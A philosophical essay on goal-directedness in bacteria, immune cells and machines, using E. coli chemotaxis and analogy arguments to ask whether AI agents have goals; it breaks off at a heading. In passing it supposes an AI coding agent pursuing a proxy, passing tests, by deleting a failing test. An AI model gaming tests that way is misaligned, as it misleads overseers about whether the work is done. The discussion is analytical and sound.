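# Agency in cells and immune systems, and what biology can show about artificial agents

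## What agency, goals and arguments from analogy are

An agent, in the sense common to biology, philosophy and computer science, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. The standard example is a human being, but many biologists also use the word for animals, plants and single cells, and engineers use it for robots and software. People have long disagreed about what more a system needs to count as an agent. The question now has practical importance because companies sell AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision, and people who debate whether those systems have goals often base their arguments on cells, immune systems and evolution.

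A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees and turns it off when the room is warm again. A bacterium swims through water and ends up near food more often than it would by chance. A language-model agent is a language model that engineers have connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. When someone tells it to repair a faulty program, it reads the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries something else. People naturally say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, the bacterium is looking for food and the AI agent wants the tests to pass. What would make any of these descriptions true, rather than just convenient?

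### Behaviour, function and goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers a stone rolling downhill, and they admitted that it was too broad to be useful without further divisions. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted a movement as an animal's behaviour only if its immediate cause was inside the animal. When a laboratory rat moves its paw towards a lever, that is the rat's behaviour, but if a scientist picks up the paw and moves it, the movement is something that happens to the rat.

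A function is what a part or trait is for, usually the effect for which evolution selected it or a designer built it. Many things have a function but no goal. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve. Rosenblueth and his co-authors gave the example of a clock, which has a designer and a use but no final state towards which its movement tends. They thought a target-seeking torpedo was different because signals from the target correct its course as it moves. They took this kind of correction, which engineers call negative feedback, to be what purpose is in both machines and animals.

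Even when a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over a day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, so the philosopher Larry Wright called constant light the goal of the movement and a steady supply of oxygen its function. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he agrees that the goal and the function differ. Light is a proxy, a signal that a system tracks in place of the outcome that selection or training shaped it to achieve. Similarly, training meant to produce working programs may produce an AI agent that works towards passing tests, and nobody will notice the difference until one of the tests is wrong.

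On the classical account, which Ernest Nagel set out in 1977, two marks identify behaviour that has a goal, persistence and plasticity. A system shows persistence when something disturbs it and changes inside it compensate, bringing it back on course. It shows plasticity when it reaches the same end from different starting points and by different routes. Nagel's example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent.

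The thermostat has persistence, because if someone opens a window, the heating runs longer until the temperature is back where it was. It is harder to say that it has plasticity. It can bring a room to 20 degrees from 5 or from 17, but its only means is to close a switch. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps closing the switch and cannot try anything else, such as shutting the window. A language-model agent has much more plasticity, since after a failed attempt to fix a bug it can try another file or rewrite the whole function.

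A marble in a bowl also has both marks. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns there if nudged. Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, roughly that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that linking them takes some organisation of parts. A room can be cold while its boiler is broken, but a marble can't be high on the side of a bowl without being pulled towards the bottom. Okasha finds the condition obscure and thinks that no version of the approach has succeeded.

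His deeper objection is that behaviour doesn't determine the goal. A thermostat's goal could be a warm room or a warm sensor. If someone holds a hot lamp next to the sensor, the room goes cold, which favours the sensor. But the goal could be either the sensor's temperature or the bend in the metal strip inside it, and eventually no test of behaviour will separate the candidates. Feedback doesn't settle the matter either, because a salmon may swim home to a stream that has dried up and so can't send it any signals.

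Okasha sees two possible explanations for why such different processes are all called goal-directed. People may project goals on to them because they all look as though a mind were aiming at something; psychologists have found that, from an early age, humans see purpose where there is none. Alternatively, goal-directed systems may all have an internal state that represents the goal, which the system compares with current conditions and uses to reduce the difference. The dial on a thermostat arguably does this, so how demanding the second proposal is depends on how strictly one defines representation.

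Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, point out that no definition of goal directedness has won general agreement. They suggest postponing the search for one and measuring how goal-directed different systems are. Persistence and plasticity are still the sensible place to start, if only because anyone can check for them by disturbing the system or blocking its usual route.

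### Four senses of "agent"

Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Samir Okasha has distinguished four senses of the word used in the sciences. A minimal agent is anything that does something, which in Dretske's sense means that the cause of its behaviour is inside it. A beating heart and a swimming bacterium qualify, but a species going extinct does not, because extinction is something that happens to it. An intelligent agent, as artificial intelligence textbooks define it, is anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. This includes virtually every organism, single cells, the vertebrate immune system and, as the simplest case, the thermostat. Economists call an agent rational when its choices are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, whatever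 goes on inside it, and researchers have looked for this consistency in rats, pigeons and insects. An intentional agent, the most demanding of the four, acts because of what it believes, wants and intends.

A language-model agent is clearly an agent in the minimal sense and in the textbook AI sense. Experiments can test whether its choices are consistent. Most people are arguing about whether it has beliefs and desires. Someone who reasons that AI agents must want things because they are agents is using the word "agent" in two different senses.

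Intentional agency is hard to establish even in animals. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for rats that have learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat, then offers the lever again. A rat that stops pressing was pressing for the sake of the food, while one that continues was acting from habit. Dickinson also required that the animal learn when the food comes to depend on a different action, but Okasha considers this second requirement too strict. Watching an animal without intervening is less reliable. Portia spiders, which hunt other animals, seem to survey the ground and then take a detour to their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Although this looks like planning, experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view.

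Okasha also distinguishes two motives for calling organisms agents. Some people mean it literally, and think agency is what distinguishes organisms from organs, ecosystems or species. Their claim is about what an organism does now, so it would also apply to an organism built in a laboratory. But cells and immune systems respond flexibly to their surroundings too, so defenders of this view need a further feature to pick out whole organisms, such as self-production, a system's continual making and repair of its own parts and boundary.

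Others talk of agents because it helps them to reason about evolved behaviour. Female rats kill malformed pups, and a biologist may explain that the mother knows the pups will die and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Nobody has to believe that the rat has any such thought. This is as-if agency: describing a system as an agent because this predicts it well, without claiming that it really is one. (Whether either kind of talk explains anything that a description of the mechanism leaves out is in dispute.)

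Okasha defends the as-if practice on the condition that the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits serve one overall end, which for evolved creatures is fitness. The parasitic liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* breaks that unity in ants. An infected ant forages like any other, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs this to complete its life cycle. The climb serves the fluke's fitness rather than the ant's, so a biologist who looks for a single goal behind everything the ant does will misinterpret it.

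### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave as-if agency its best-known form. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical changes through the machine, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could instead take the design stance, following the program's instructions and assuming every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The player works out what information the machine has about the board, supposes its goal is checkmate, and expects the most reasonable move.

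The method works only if the machine is well designed for its goal. Dennett argued that natural selection justifies this assumption for living things, so a visitor to a distant planet could work out what its inhabitants needed and predict their behaviour from that, however strange they looked. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which does not imply that it really has them. He later denied that there is a sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one did. Okasha suspects he may be right, and notes that experiments on behaviour could not find such a line even if it existed.

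Without some limit, the intentional stance applies to too many things. Dennett was willing to extend it to a thermostat, which closed the switch because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that all those episodes share and that the animal's other behaviour lacks, but they are all attempts to get food. The thermostat's wiring already explains every episode of its behaviour, so talk of wanting adds nothing. Having several routes to a goal is therefore a reason for taking the stance as well as a mark of the behaviour.

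Whether a system has agency, whether it is conscious and whether it has moral status are three separate questions. The first is about what the system does and what causes it to do that, the second about whether it has any experience at all, and the third about whether its interests count for their own sake. In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a computer can predict its moves just as well while ignoring whether it is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. According to the science writer Philip Ball, hardly anyone in biology now makes agency depend on conscious intention. A philosopher may still try to connect the three, for example by arguing that any being whose goals can be frustrated has interests, but that connection needs its own argument. Proof that a cell or a program pursues a target would not show that it feels anything.

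### Arguments from analogy

When people can't tell by inspecting a machine whether it has goals, they tend to reason from a case they know better. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements. The better-known case is called the source and the other is called the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with the premises that the source and target are similar in certain respects and that the source has some further feature, and concludes that the target has that feature too, or a similar one.

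Bad arguments can also take this form. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and rotate, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they were inhabited. More similarities would not necessarily have made his argument stronger. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is very cold today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars resembles the lakes more closely. But ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold makes life less likely.

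In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to assess arguments from analogy. She listed the source's features in one column and the target's in another, then examined how the source's features relate to one another as well as the similarities between the columns, which are all that most people consider. She required that source and target share observable properties, that causal relations connect those properties with the feature one wants to infer, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential. Heat, for instance, looked like a fluid until physicists found that it was not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse judged that the analogy had failed.

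Her conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between any of them and attraction to pointed metal, but still predicted correctly that pointed rods would attract lightning. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, requires only that a good analogical argument articulate a clear relationship that can be generalised. This means that the shared features must have a definite causal, statistical or mathematical connection to the inferred one in the source, and that the source and target must not differ in a way that matters to the conclusion (a critical disanalogy). In arguments about goals and minds, the relevant connection is causal, so the shared features must be among those that produce the goal or mind in the source.

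Two popular arguments about AI fail this requirement. The first is that cells pursue targets without minds, so AI agents, which also pursue targets, have no minds either. Even if cells have no minds, which a few biologists would contest, pursuing targets isn't what makes them mindless, since cats have minds and pursue mice. A mindless cell probably has no mind because it lacks something, perhaps a nervous system or anything that serves the same function, and whether an AI agent lacks that too is the question at issue.

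The other argument is that AI agents have goals because organisms that behave like them have goals. Suppose the organism is a rat that passes Dickinson's test, and "goal" means an inner representation of the outcome that drives the behaviour. The shared feature is again the outward behaviour, but in the rat that behaviour is an effect of the representation, not its cause. Other causes can have similar effects, as the Portia spider shows. An advocate could repair the argument by finding the same kind of representation in the machine, but that finding would then matter more than the rat. If "goal" means only persistence and plasticity, we can test the machine for them directly, without comparing it to a rat.

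Both arguments start from a similarity in behaviour that is compatible with either answer. People who find one argument obvious and the other absurd had probably reached their conclusion before considering either.

### Four uses of an analogy

Biological cases are still useful, because predicting a hidden property is only one use of an analogy, and the most demanding. A single case can also serve as a counterexample. A white blood cell following a bacterium refutes the claim that nothing can track a moving target without a brain, however little the cell resembles a computer. This removes a reason for thinking that a target-tracking machine must have a mind, but leaves open whether it has one.

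People also use analogies to form hypotheses. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that the real test was how many facts the theory explained. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, remarks that people typically turn to analogy in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, which is a fair description of research on AI agents. But researchers can keep relying on a fruitful analogy after the evidence no longer supports it. Some nineteenth-century physicists took atoms to be something like tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for harmonic patterns for years, until quantum theory explained spectral lines in an entirely different way.

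Sometimes the source and target of an analogy obey equations of the same form. The voltage drop along a wire is the current times a constant resistance, Δv = iR, and the pressure drop along a pipe is the rate of flow times a constant, Δp = V̇k. Whatever follows from the shared equation is true of both systems, as far as the equation holds. Engineers have used water in pipes to work out stresses in structures they had not yet built.

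Rosenblueth and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to animals and machines. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, corrects too hard and swings ever more widely until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, moves in much the same way when lifting a glass of water, and spills it. From this they conjectured that the cerebellum controls feedback in voluntary movement. They did not claim that patient and machine were alike in other respects, and stressed that the insides of organisms and machines differ deeply. Shared equations are also easy to find, so they are weak evidence that two things are alike in other ways. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, obey the same logical rules, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines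 to gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

Hesse's and Bartha's conditions are hardest to meet when an argument predicts a property that nobody has observed. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as drugs against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine, and he guessed correctly that it would also dull pain. His guess rested on a likeness in chemical structure as well as in behaviour, and researchers confirmed it in rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people before anyone relied on it. An argument from the behaviour of cells or animals to the goals of an AI agent usually has only a likeness in behaviour to support it.

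## How a bacterium finds food, and whether it has a goal

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped bacterium, about two micrometres long, that lives in the human gut. It swims towards certain sugars and amino acids and away from some other chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It has no nervous system, and biologists know nearly every protein involved in chemotaxis, so it is a good example for studying what having a goal would consist of in a very simple system.

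### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims by rotating several long helical filaments called flagella. When all their motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Biologists call this movement a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, roughly random direction.

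In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published observations from a microscope that automatically followed single cells. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces one of their tracks, in which a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. Runs averaged about a second, though the longest in this track lasted 3.57 seconds. Their lengths were random, and the chance that a run would end in the next instant did not depend on how long it had already lasted. Berg (1988) put the average tumble at about 0.1 second.

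The cell cannot turn towards food, but its runs last longer when they happen to carry it into higher concentrations of an attractant, so over many runs it drifts up the gradient. A walker in thick fog could climb a hill the same way, by setting off in random directions and going further whenever the ground rises. The cell needs a memory to do this, because it has to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago.

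### The signal and the memory

Receptor proteins span the cell's membrane, and each kind binds particular chemicals at its outer end. Tar, for example, responds to the amino acid aspartate, and Tsr to the amino acid serine. An enzyme called CheA is attached to the receptors' inner ends. When little attractant is present, CheA is active and adds phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate group diffuses to the motors and binds to them, making them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell runs for longer. This whole response takes well under a second.

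Without a slower process that restores CheA's activity, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble, and it couldn't respond if one side of the broth were richer still. In this process, an enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. A receptor with more methyl groups keeps CheA more active, and active CheA switches on CheB. So when attractant makes CheA less active, CheB removes methyl groups more slowly, they build up on the receptors, and CheA's activity returns to its old level over seconds or minutes. By then the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration the cell has recently been in, and so acts as the cell's memory.

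### Exact adaptation as integral feedback

The whole arrangement fits into two lines of a simplified model. Let *a* be the activity of CheA, *m* the level of methylation and *s* the strength of the stimulus:

a = m − s

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

In the first line, methylation raises activity and attractant lowers it. In the second, methylation changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the activity and a set point, a₀, at which CheR and CheB work equally fast, with *k* as the constant of proportionality. Because *s* does not appear in the second line, methylation stops changing only when a = a₀, whatever the concentration is. Biologists call this exact or perfect adaptation. Engineers call the mechanism integral feedback, because *m* at any moment is its starting value plus *k* times the accumulated error, the integral of a₀ − a over time.

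Suppose the set point is 10, there is no attractant, and *m* is also 10. Adding attractant then raises *s* to 6, so activity falls at once to 4 and the cell runs for longer. Activity then recovers as a(t) = 10 − 6e^(−kt). If *k* is 0.1 per second, activity is back to 7.8 after ten seconds and to 9.7 after thirty, while *m* rises towards 16. Once activity has recovered, a second jump of 6 in *s* would produce the same response, with *m* ending near 22. In the living cell, *s* grows roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so doubling a weak concentration has about the same effect as doubling a strong one. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* compares this to the Weber–Fechner law, which describes the same pattern in the senses.

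A cell that swims up a gradient meets a steady rise instead of a jump. If *s* increases at a rate *r*, activity settles at a₀ − r/k and stays there while the rise continues. With *r* at 0.2 per second, it settles at 8, below the set point, and tumbles stay rarer than usual. CheA activity therefore measures how fast conditions are improving. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes this feedback in engineering terms as a differentiator combined with a filter against rapid noise. A smaller *k* gives a larger signal but makes it depend on conditions further in the past. Exact adaptation doesn't determine which *k* is best, and Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, treat the effect of the adaptation rate on navigation as an open problem.

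Researchers took some time to see why real cells should obey the second equation. In earlier models, activity returned exactly to its old level only if the amounts of the proteins were finely balanced. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed that CheB acts only on active receptors while CheR works at a constant rate. Methylation then depends on activity alone, and adaptation is exact for a wide range of protein amounts. Yi and colleagues recognised this as integral feedback in 2000, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits them with showing that this feedback produces perfect adaptation in chemotaxis.

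Uri Alon and colleagues tested the proposal in 1999. They used cells that could not make CheR normally and supplied them with amounts ranging from less than usual to about fifty times the usual amount. Then they added a large dose of attractant and compared how often the cells tumbled before the dose and after they had recovered from it. The amount of CheR greatly affected both the ordinary rate of tumbling and the time the cells took to recover. But whatever the amount, the recovered cells tumbled about as often as before the dose. Barkai and Leibler's model predicts this, since more CheR changes the set point and the speed of recovery but does not bring *s* into the second equation.

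The equation is still an idealisation. When Berg and Brown mixed serine evenly into the liquid, the runs became much longer even though there was no gradient to climb, which suggests that the cells had not fully adapted during the observation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that nearly perfect adaptation is probably good enough for a cell.

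If the bacterium has a goal, it has to do with where the cell ends up rather than with a₀, the level to which CheA's activity returns after a disturbance. A starving cell stuck to a glass slide would return to a₀ just as well as a swimming one, and a cell that is successfully climbing a gradient holds its activity away from a₀. The feedback loop works more like resetting a kitchen scale to zero before adding the next ingredient.

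### Attraction without nourishment

The obvious candidate for a bacterium's goal is food, but *E. coli* isn't attracted to every chemical that can nourish it. In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria detected the energy they obtained from a chemical, which would tie their swimming closely to nourishment. Julius Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). He filled a fine glass tube with a solution, pushed it into a suspension of *E. coli*, waited an hour and counted the bacteria inside. Glucose attracted up to 187,000 of them. Glycerol drew no more than the few thousand that wander into a tube with no attractant, although *E. coli* can live on glycerol alone. The cells were also attracted to serine but not to pyruvate, which is one of the first things they turn serine into and which they readily use for energy.

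Adler then tested two mutant strains that could not use galactose, a sugar that normal *E. coli* both eats and swims towards. One strain had defects in all three genes for the enzymes that break galactose down, and the other lacked those genes. Both still swam strongly towards galactose, which he had purified to remove any traces of glucose that might have attracted them. Other mutants digested a chemical normally but no longer swam towards it. He concluded that the cells detect the chemicals directly, with receptors separate from the enzymes that digest them.

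So *E. coli* tracks a proxy for food. Where its ancestors lived, a cell that swam towards galactose could usually eat it, so cells did not need to evolve a way to check that they could. A 2022 review by Keegstra and colleagues, cited in Hugh Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, found that even in normal cells there is only a very noisy relation between how strongly a compound attracts bacteria and how much it helps them grow. Keegstra and colleagues suggest that chemotaxis has other uses, such as spreading into new territory.

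Other bacteria track something closer to nourishment. Poole, Smith and Armitage found in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants* that this species swims towards the amino acid alanine but not towards a close chemical relative, 2-aminoisobutyrate, which it takes up by the same route but can't metabolise. *E. coli* is attracted to that compound, though it can hardly use it either. Watching the two species swim towards ordinary food wouldn't reveal this difference, because it shows only with a substance that separates the chemical signal from the nutritional benefit. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have more complicated chemotaxis pathways than *E. coli*, with several versions of its proteins.

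Adler's galactose experiment resembles Dickinson's test of whether a rat goes on pressing a lever for spoiled food. The mutant cells kept swimming toward galactose even though they couldn't use it. The comparison is imperfect, because the rat gets a chance to learn that the food is now bad and the mutants had no such chance. But it is hard to see how they could have learned that galactose was useless, since the chemotaxis pathway contains nothing that detects whether food benefited the cell. If chemotaxis in *E. coli* has a goal, as distinct from its function of nourishing the cell, the best candidate is a higher concentration of whatever attractants its receptors detect.

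### Three views of the swimming cell

Chemotaxis is goal-directed by the usual marks of persistence and plasticity, at least on average over many runs. Cells find the tube from any side, and those that stray tend to come back. But they have only one pathway for doing this, and when it fails they have no substitute, much like a thermostat with a broken boiler. In 1967 Armstrong, Adler and Dahl described 40 mutants that swam well but showed no chemotaxis. The one they studied most closely grew at a normal rate but swam at random and did not respond to oxygen, glucose or any of three amino acids.

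That counts against part of Fermín Fulda's case, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, for treating the bacterium as an agent. Fulda argues that a description of the mechanism by which a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient leaves out two things. The first is that the cell would have drawn on another part of its repertoire if the pathway had failed or conditions had been different. The second is the cell's success, since in the mechanical account the cell swims as it does because of earlier causes, and whether it reaches the glucose is incidental. He thinks we can explain why the behaviour is adaptive only by saying that the cell needs nourishment, that glucose provides it, and that the cell swims in the way that getting glucose requires. This makes the bacterium an agent in his sense, a system with goals of its own, though he doesn't credit it with mental states. A guided missile doesn't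 qualify, because its designers supplied the goal.

The non-chemotactic mutants had no other way to find food by swimming. Fulda could reply that he is talking about the whole organism, and bacteria do adjust their metabolism in many ways when nutrients change. The galactose mutants are a harder case for him. He holds that if the surroundings had offered the cell something different, it would have responded differently, but galactose offered these cells nothing and they responded as before. He can answer that his claim holds only other things being equal, and that a goal, on his account, sets a standard by which a response can be wrong. The mutants could still be seeking food when they respond to galactose, just as a fox is when it eats poisoned bait.

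We can say that about the fox because we have other evidence of what foxes seek. With the mutant bacterium, we have to decide whether it failed to get nourishment or succeeded in reaching galactose, and its behaviour fits the second description at least as well. The evolutionary history of the receptor would support the first, but Fulda wants his notion of a goal to be independent of natural selection. He can point out that the cell needs nourishment now, but its swimming doesn't depend on that need being met.

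Babcock and McShea argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that what directs a bacterium is outside the cell. Nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the food is, and they argue that the same is true of goal-directed things in general. For example, a dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to walk in a straight line away from a dung pile. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their upward view, the beetles could no longer find their way. According to Babcock and McShea's field theory, a thing is goal-directed when a larger field surrounds and guides it, as the light guides the beetle and the chemical gradient guides the bacterium.

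They use "agency" to mean something else, the degree to which a system's own parts control what it does. By this measure, a bacterium swimming aimlessly outside any gradient has more agency than one on its way to food, because nothing external is directing it. They accept this odd result, even though the aimless bacterium starves, because they think organisms do best by giving up some of their agency to the environment.

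Babcock and McShea are right that the information comes from outside, which helps explain how so little machinery can do so much. But the gradient doesn't determine how the cell responds. A normal cell will climb a gradient that a non-chemotactic mutant won't. They allow for this, saying that the internal mechanism determines whether a thing responds to a field at all. The mechanism also determines the direction of the response. In Desmond's summary of the receptors, serine attracts *E. coli* and leucine repels it, and both act through Tsr. A leucine gradient provides information about where the concentration is higher, but the cell's own wiring makes it move toward the lower concentration.

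The same division applies to a language-model agent repairing a program. Error messages help it locate the fault, much as the gradient guides the bacterium, and without them it might well fail to find it. But whether it responds to a failing test by fixing the program or by deleting the test depends on the agent. Under field theory, a rock falling down a well also counts as minimally goal-directed, and a hurricane has a little agency. On that view, "goal-directed" and "agency" both apply to AI agents, but the terms imply very little about them.

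Desmond accepts that bacteria are goal-directed but denies that this makes them agents. He says an agent causes its own behaviour. He writes an organism's behaviour as a function of its sensory inputs, B = f(Γ), and asks what explains *f*. If natural selection has shaped *f* so that each kind of input leads to a response that was advantageous in the past, then selection has already determined what the organism will do. The organism no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. People can program negative feedback into a machine, so finding it in a cell doesn't show that the cell has anything more than a well-designed function.

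Desmond proposes looking instead for deliberation, which he defines as weighing conflicting goals in a situation where natural selection hasn't provided a way to choose between them. His example is a gazelle feeding as a lion approaches. It has inherited mechanisms for eating and for fleeing, but perhaps none that determines exactly when to switch from one to the other. If so, the gazelle itself decides. *E. coli* might face conflicts too, since its receptors can send opposing signals, and experimenters have seen the cells pause when this happens. Desmond doesn't claim that the cells deliberate. He says biologists would need to find out whether each cell resolves the conflict in its own way, depending on its particular circumstances, or follows an inherited rule.

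The existing evidence favours the view that the cell follows a rule. When experimenters gave cells mixed stimuli, they could describe the response as a response to one combined stimulus, which is what would happen if the cell simply added up the signals. Individual tracks are irregular, but by Berg and Brown's statistics most of that irregularity is due to chance, and Desmond himself says that random choice isn't agency.

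A more basic problem with Desmond's argument is that it treats where a behaviour came from as settling whether the organism is responsible for it now. Natural selection produced people's thirst, but they still drink because they want water. Similarly, even if training has shaped every response of an AI agent, the agent could still have goals, because training could have produced an inner representation of a goal that drives its behaviour. Desmond does show that behaviour can be goal-directed without such a representation, and the known mechanism in *E. coli* doesn't need one.

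### Wentworth's test

The bacterium also appears in debates about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with people's values. In *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, the researcher John Wentworth proposes that anyone with an alignment method test it by putting some *E. coli* under a microscope, zooming in until they see four or five cells, and using the method to satisfy those cells' values. The human takes the place of the powerful AI, and the bacteria that of people.

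Wentworth anticipates three objections. The first is that the cells want to reproduce as much as possible. He answers that evolution selected them for reproduction, but the cells themselves have "frozen-in values" that only approximate it. People wouldn't want an AI to maximise the number of their descendants either. The second is that the cells have no consistent values and just execute a few simple algorithms. He replies that humans aren't consistent either, so a method needs to handle inconsistency. The third is that the cells are too simple to learn or reflect. He replies that humans will run into similar limits once a problem requires enough computation.

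Adler's experiments and the chemotaxis equations make it hard to say what an experimenter could give a bacterium to satisfy any goal it has. The galactose mutants swim towards galactose but can't eat it. A uniform concentration of aspartate would lengthen the cells' runs only until they adapted, after which they would tumble as often as before. To keep the runs long, the experimenter would have to raise the concentration forever or disable CheA, which would leave a cell that runs without stopping and can't find anything. Ordinary food would help the cells grow, but growth is closer to what natural selection favours than to anything the chemotaxis pathway detects.

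One commenter proposed a procedure for identifying a bacterium's ultimate goals. It would isolate each of the bacterium's one to four thousand proteins, list the effects of each, keep the effects that ten or more proteins produce, and map what causes what. Conditions with many causes and few effects would be the most likely ultimate goals. He admitted that the culture would mutate faster than anyone could finish the work, but the procedure would probably give wrong results even if the culture did not mutate. In chemotaxis, many kinds of receptor feed into one signal, phosphorylated CheY, which does little besides make the motors reverse. By this criterion, that tumbling signal would look like an ultimate goal, when it is only a point where the cell's signaling pathways converge.

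Other commenters thought the test unfair. They argued that people can say which wiser version of themselves they would trust to judge what they value, and that version could name a wiser one again. This process may break down at some point, but *E. coli* can't even begin it. They also argued that people will have designed the AI and can answer its questions. Wentworth conceded that the bacterium is useless for reasoning directly about methods that rely on reflection. But he added that if we lack the tools to think about the values of a single cell, we presumably can't tell whether such a process would end up anywhere near human values. He also said a cell could in principle answer questions by swimming up one of two channels on a chip. The critic replied that people can build a way of communicating into an AI, but would have to discover one for bacteria.

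The critics are more convincing on these points. Failing on something that can't be asked is not a flaw in a method that works by asking people what they want. Another commenter went further and said that a correct procedure for finding a system's desires should give no defined result for a bacterium. That seems a good answer, but Wentworth's test rules it out by assuming that the cells have values to satisfy. The test also assumes whose values count. As one reader remarked, an AI might equally well serve the population, the ecosystem or, in our case, the worms in our guts.

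The test is more useful for methods that try to identify a system's goals from its internal workings. Wentworth describes such a project in *Embedded Agency*. He asks what equations we would solve to recover *E. coli*'s model of the world and its utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), given a complete physical model of the bacterium. He asks the same about a trained neural network whose parameters are all known. A commenter objected that such systems don't even approximately maximise anything, just as a robot that merely fires at whatever is blue doesn't. Wentworth replied that critics of this kind treat the system as a black box. He argued that by examining its internals, we can see what it would do in other circumstances and what it represents, without having to infer either from its behaviour.

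Biologists have largely worked out the mechanism of chemotaxis. They found a memory of recent concentrations and a comparison with the present, but nothing that represents where food is or whether the last meal was nourishing. This rules out nourishment as something the pathway itself aims at, which watching normal cells could not have done. It doesn't establish a unique utility function, because the same equations fit a description of the bacterium as preferring more aspartate or as following a rule about when to tumble, and nothing else in the mechanism decides between them.

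Researchers could therefore first test a method for reading goals from a mechanism on three strains whose behaviour is already known: normal *E. coli*, the mutants that can't digest galactose, and the mutants that swim but can't do chemotaxis. The method should find that the first two pursue galactose in the same way, though only the normal strain benefits, and that the third doesn't pursue it. If it gives "reproduction" as the goal of all three, it is identifying what selection favoured rather than what each strain does. Applied to a trained network, such a method would probably give a low error score as the network's goal, because that is what training selected for. Failing the test in this way would be a good reason to distrust the method, but passing would be weaker evidence in its favour, because biologists already knew which proteins mattered and what each one did, and nobody has a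 comparable parts list for a large language model.

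## A white blood cell chasing a bacterium, and the dispute over agency in biology

In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a human neutrophil chasing a bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. Neutrophils are the most common white blood cells, and they kill many microbes by swallowing them. In the film, the neutrophil crawls among red blood cells, changing direction to follow the bacterium as it zigzags, and eventually catches and engulfs it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, opens with this film because viewers almost inevitably see a predator and its prey, "each trying to out-maneuver the other".

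The bacterium, *Staphylococcus*, isn't trying to escape. It has no flagella and can't swim, so it moves only when the surrounding fluid and cells push it. The neutrophil does move under its own power, and its turns depend on where the bacterium is. But a film of one neutrophil can't show what the cell is following, or what it would do if there were something else to follow.

### How the chase works

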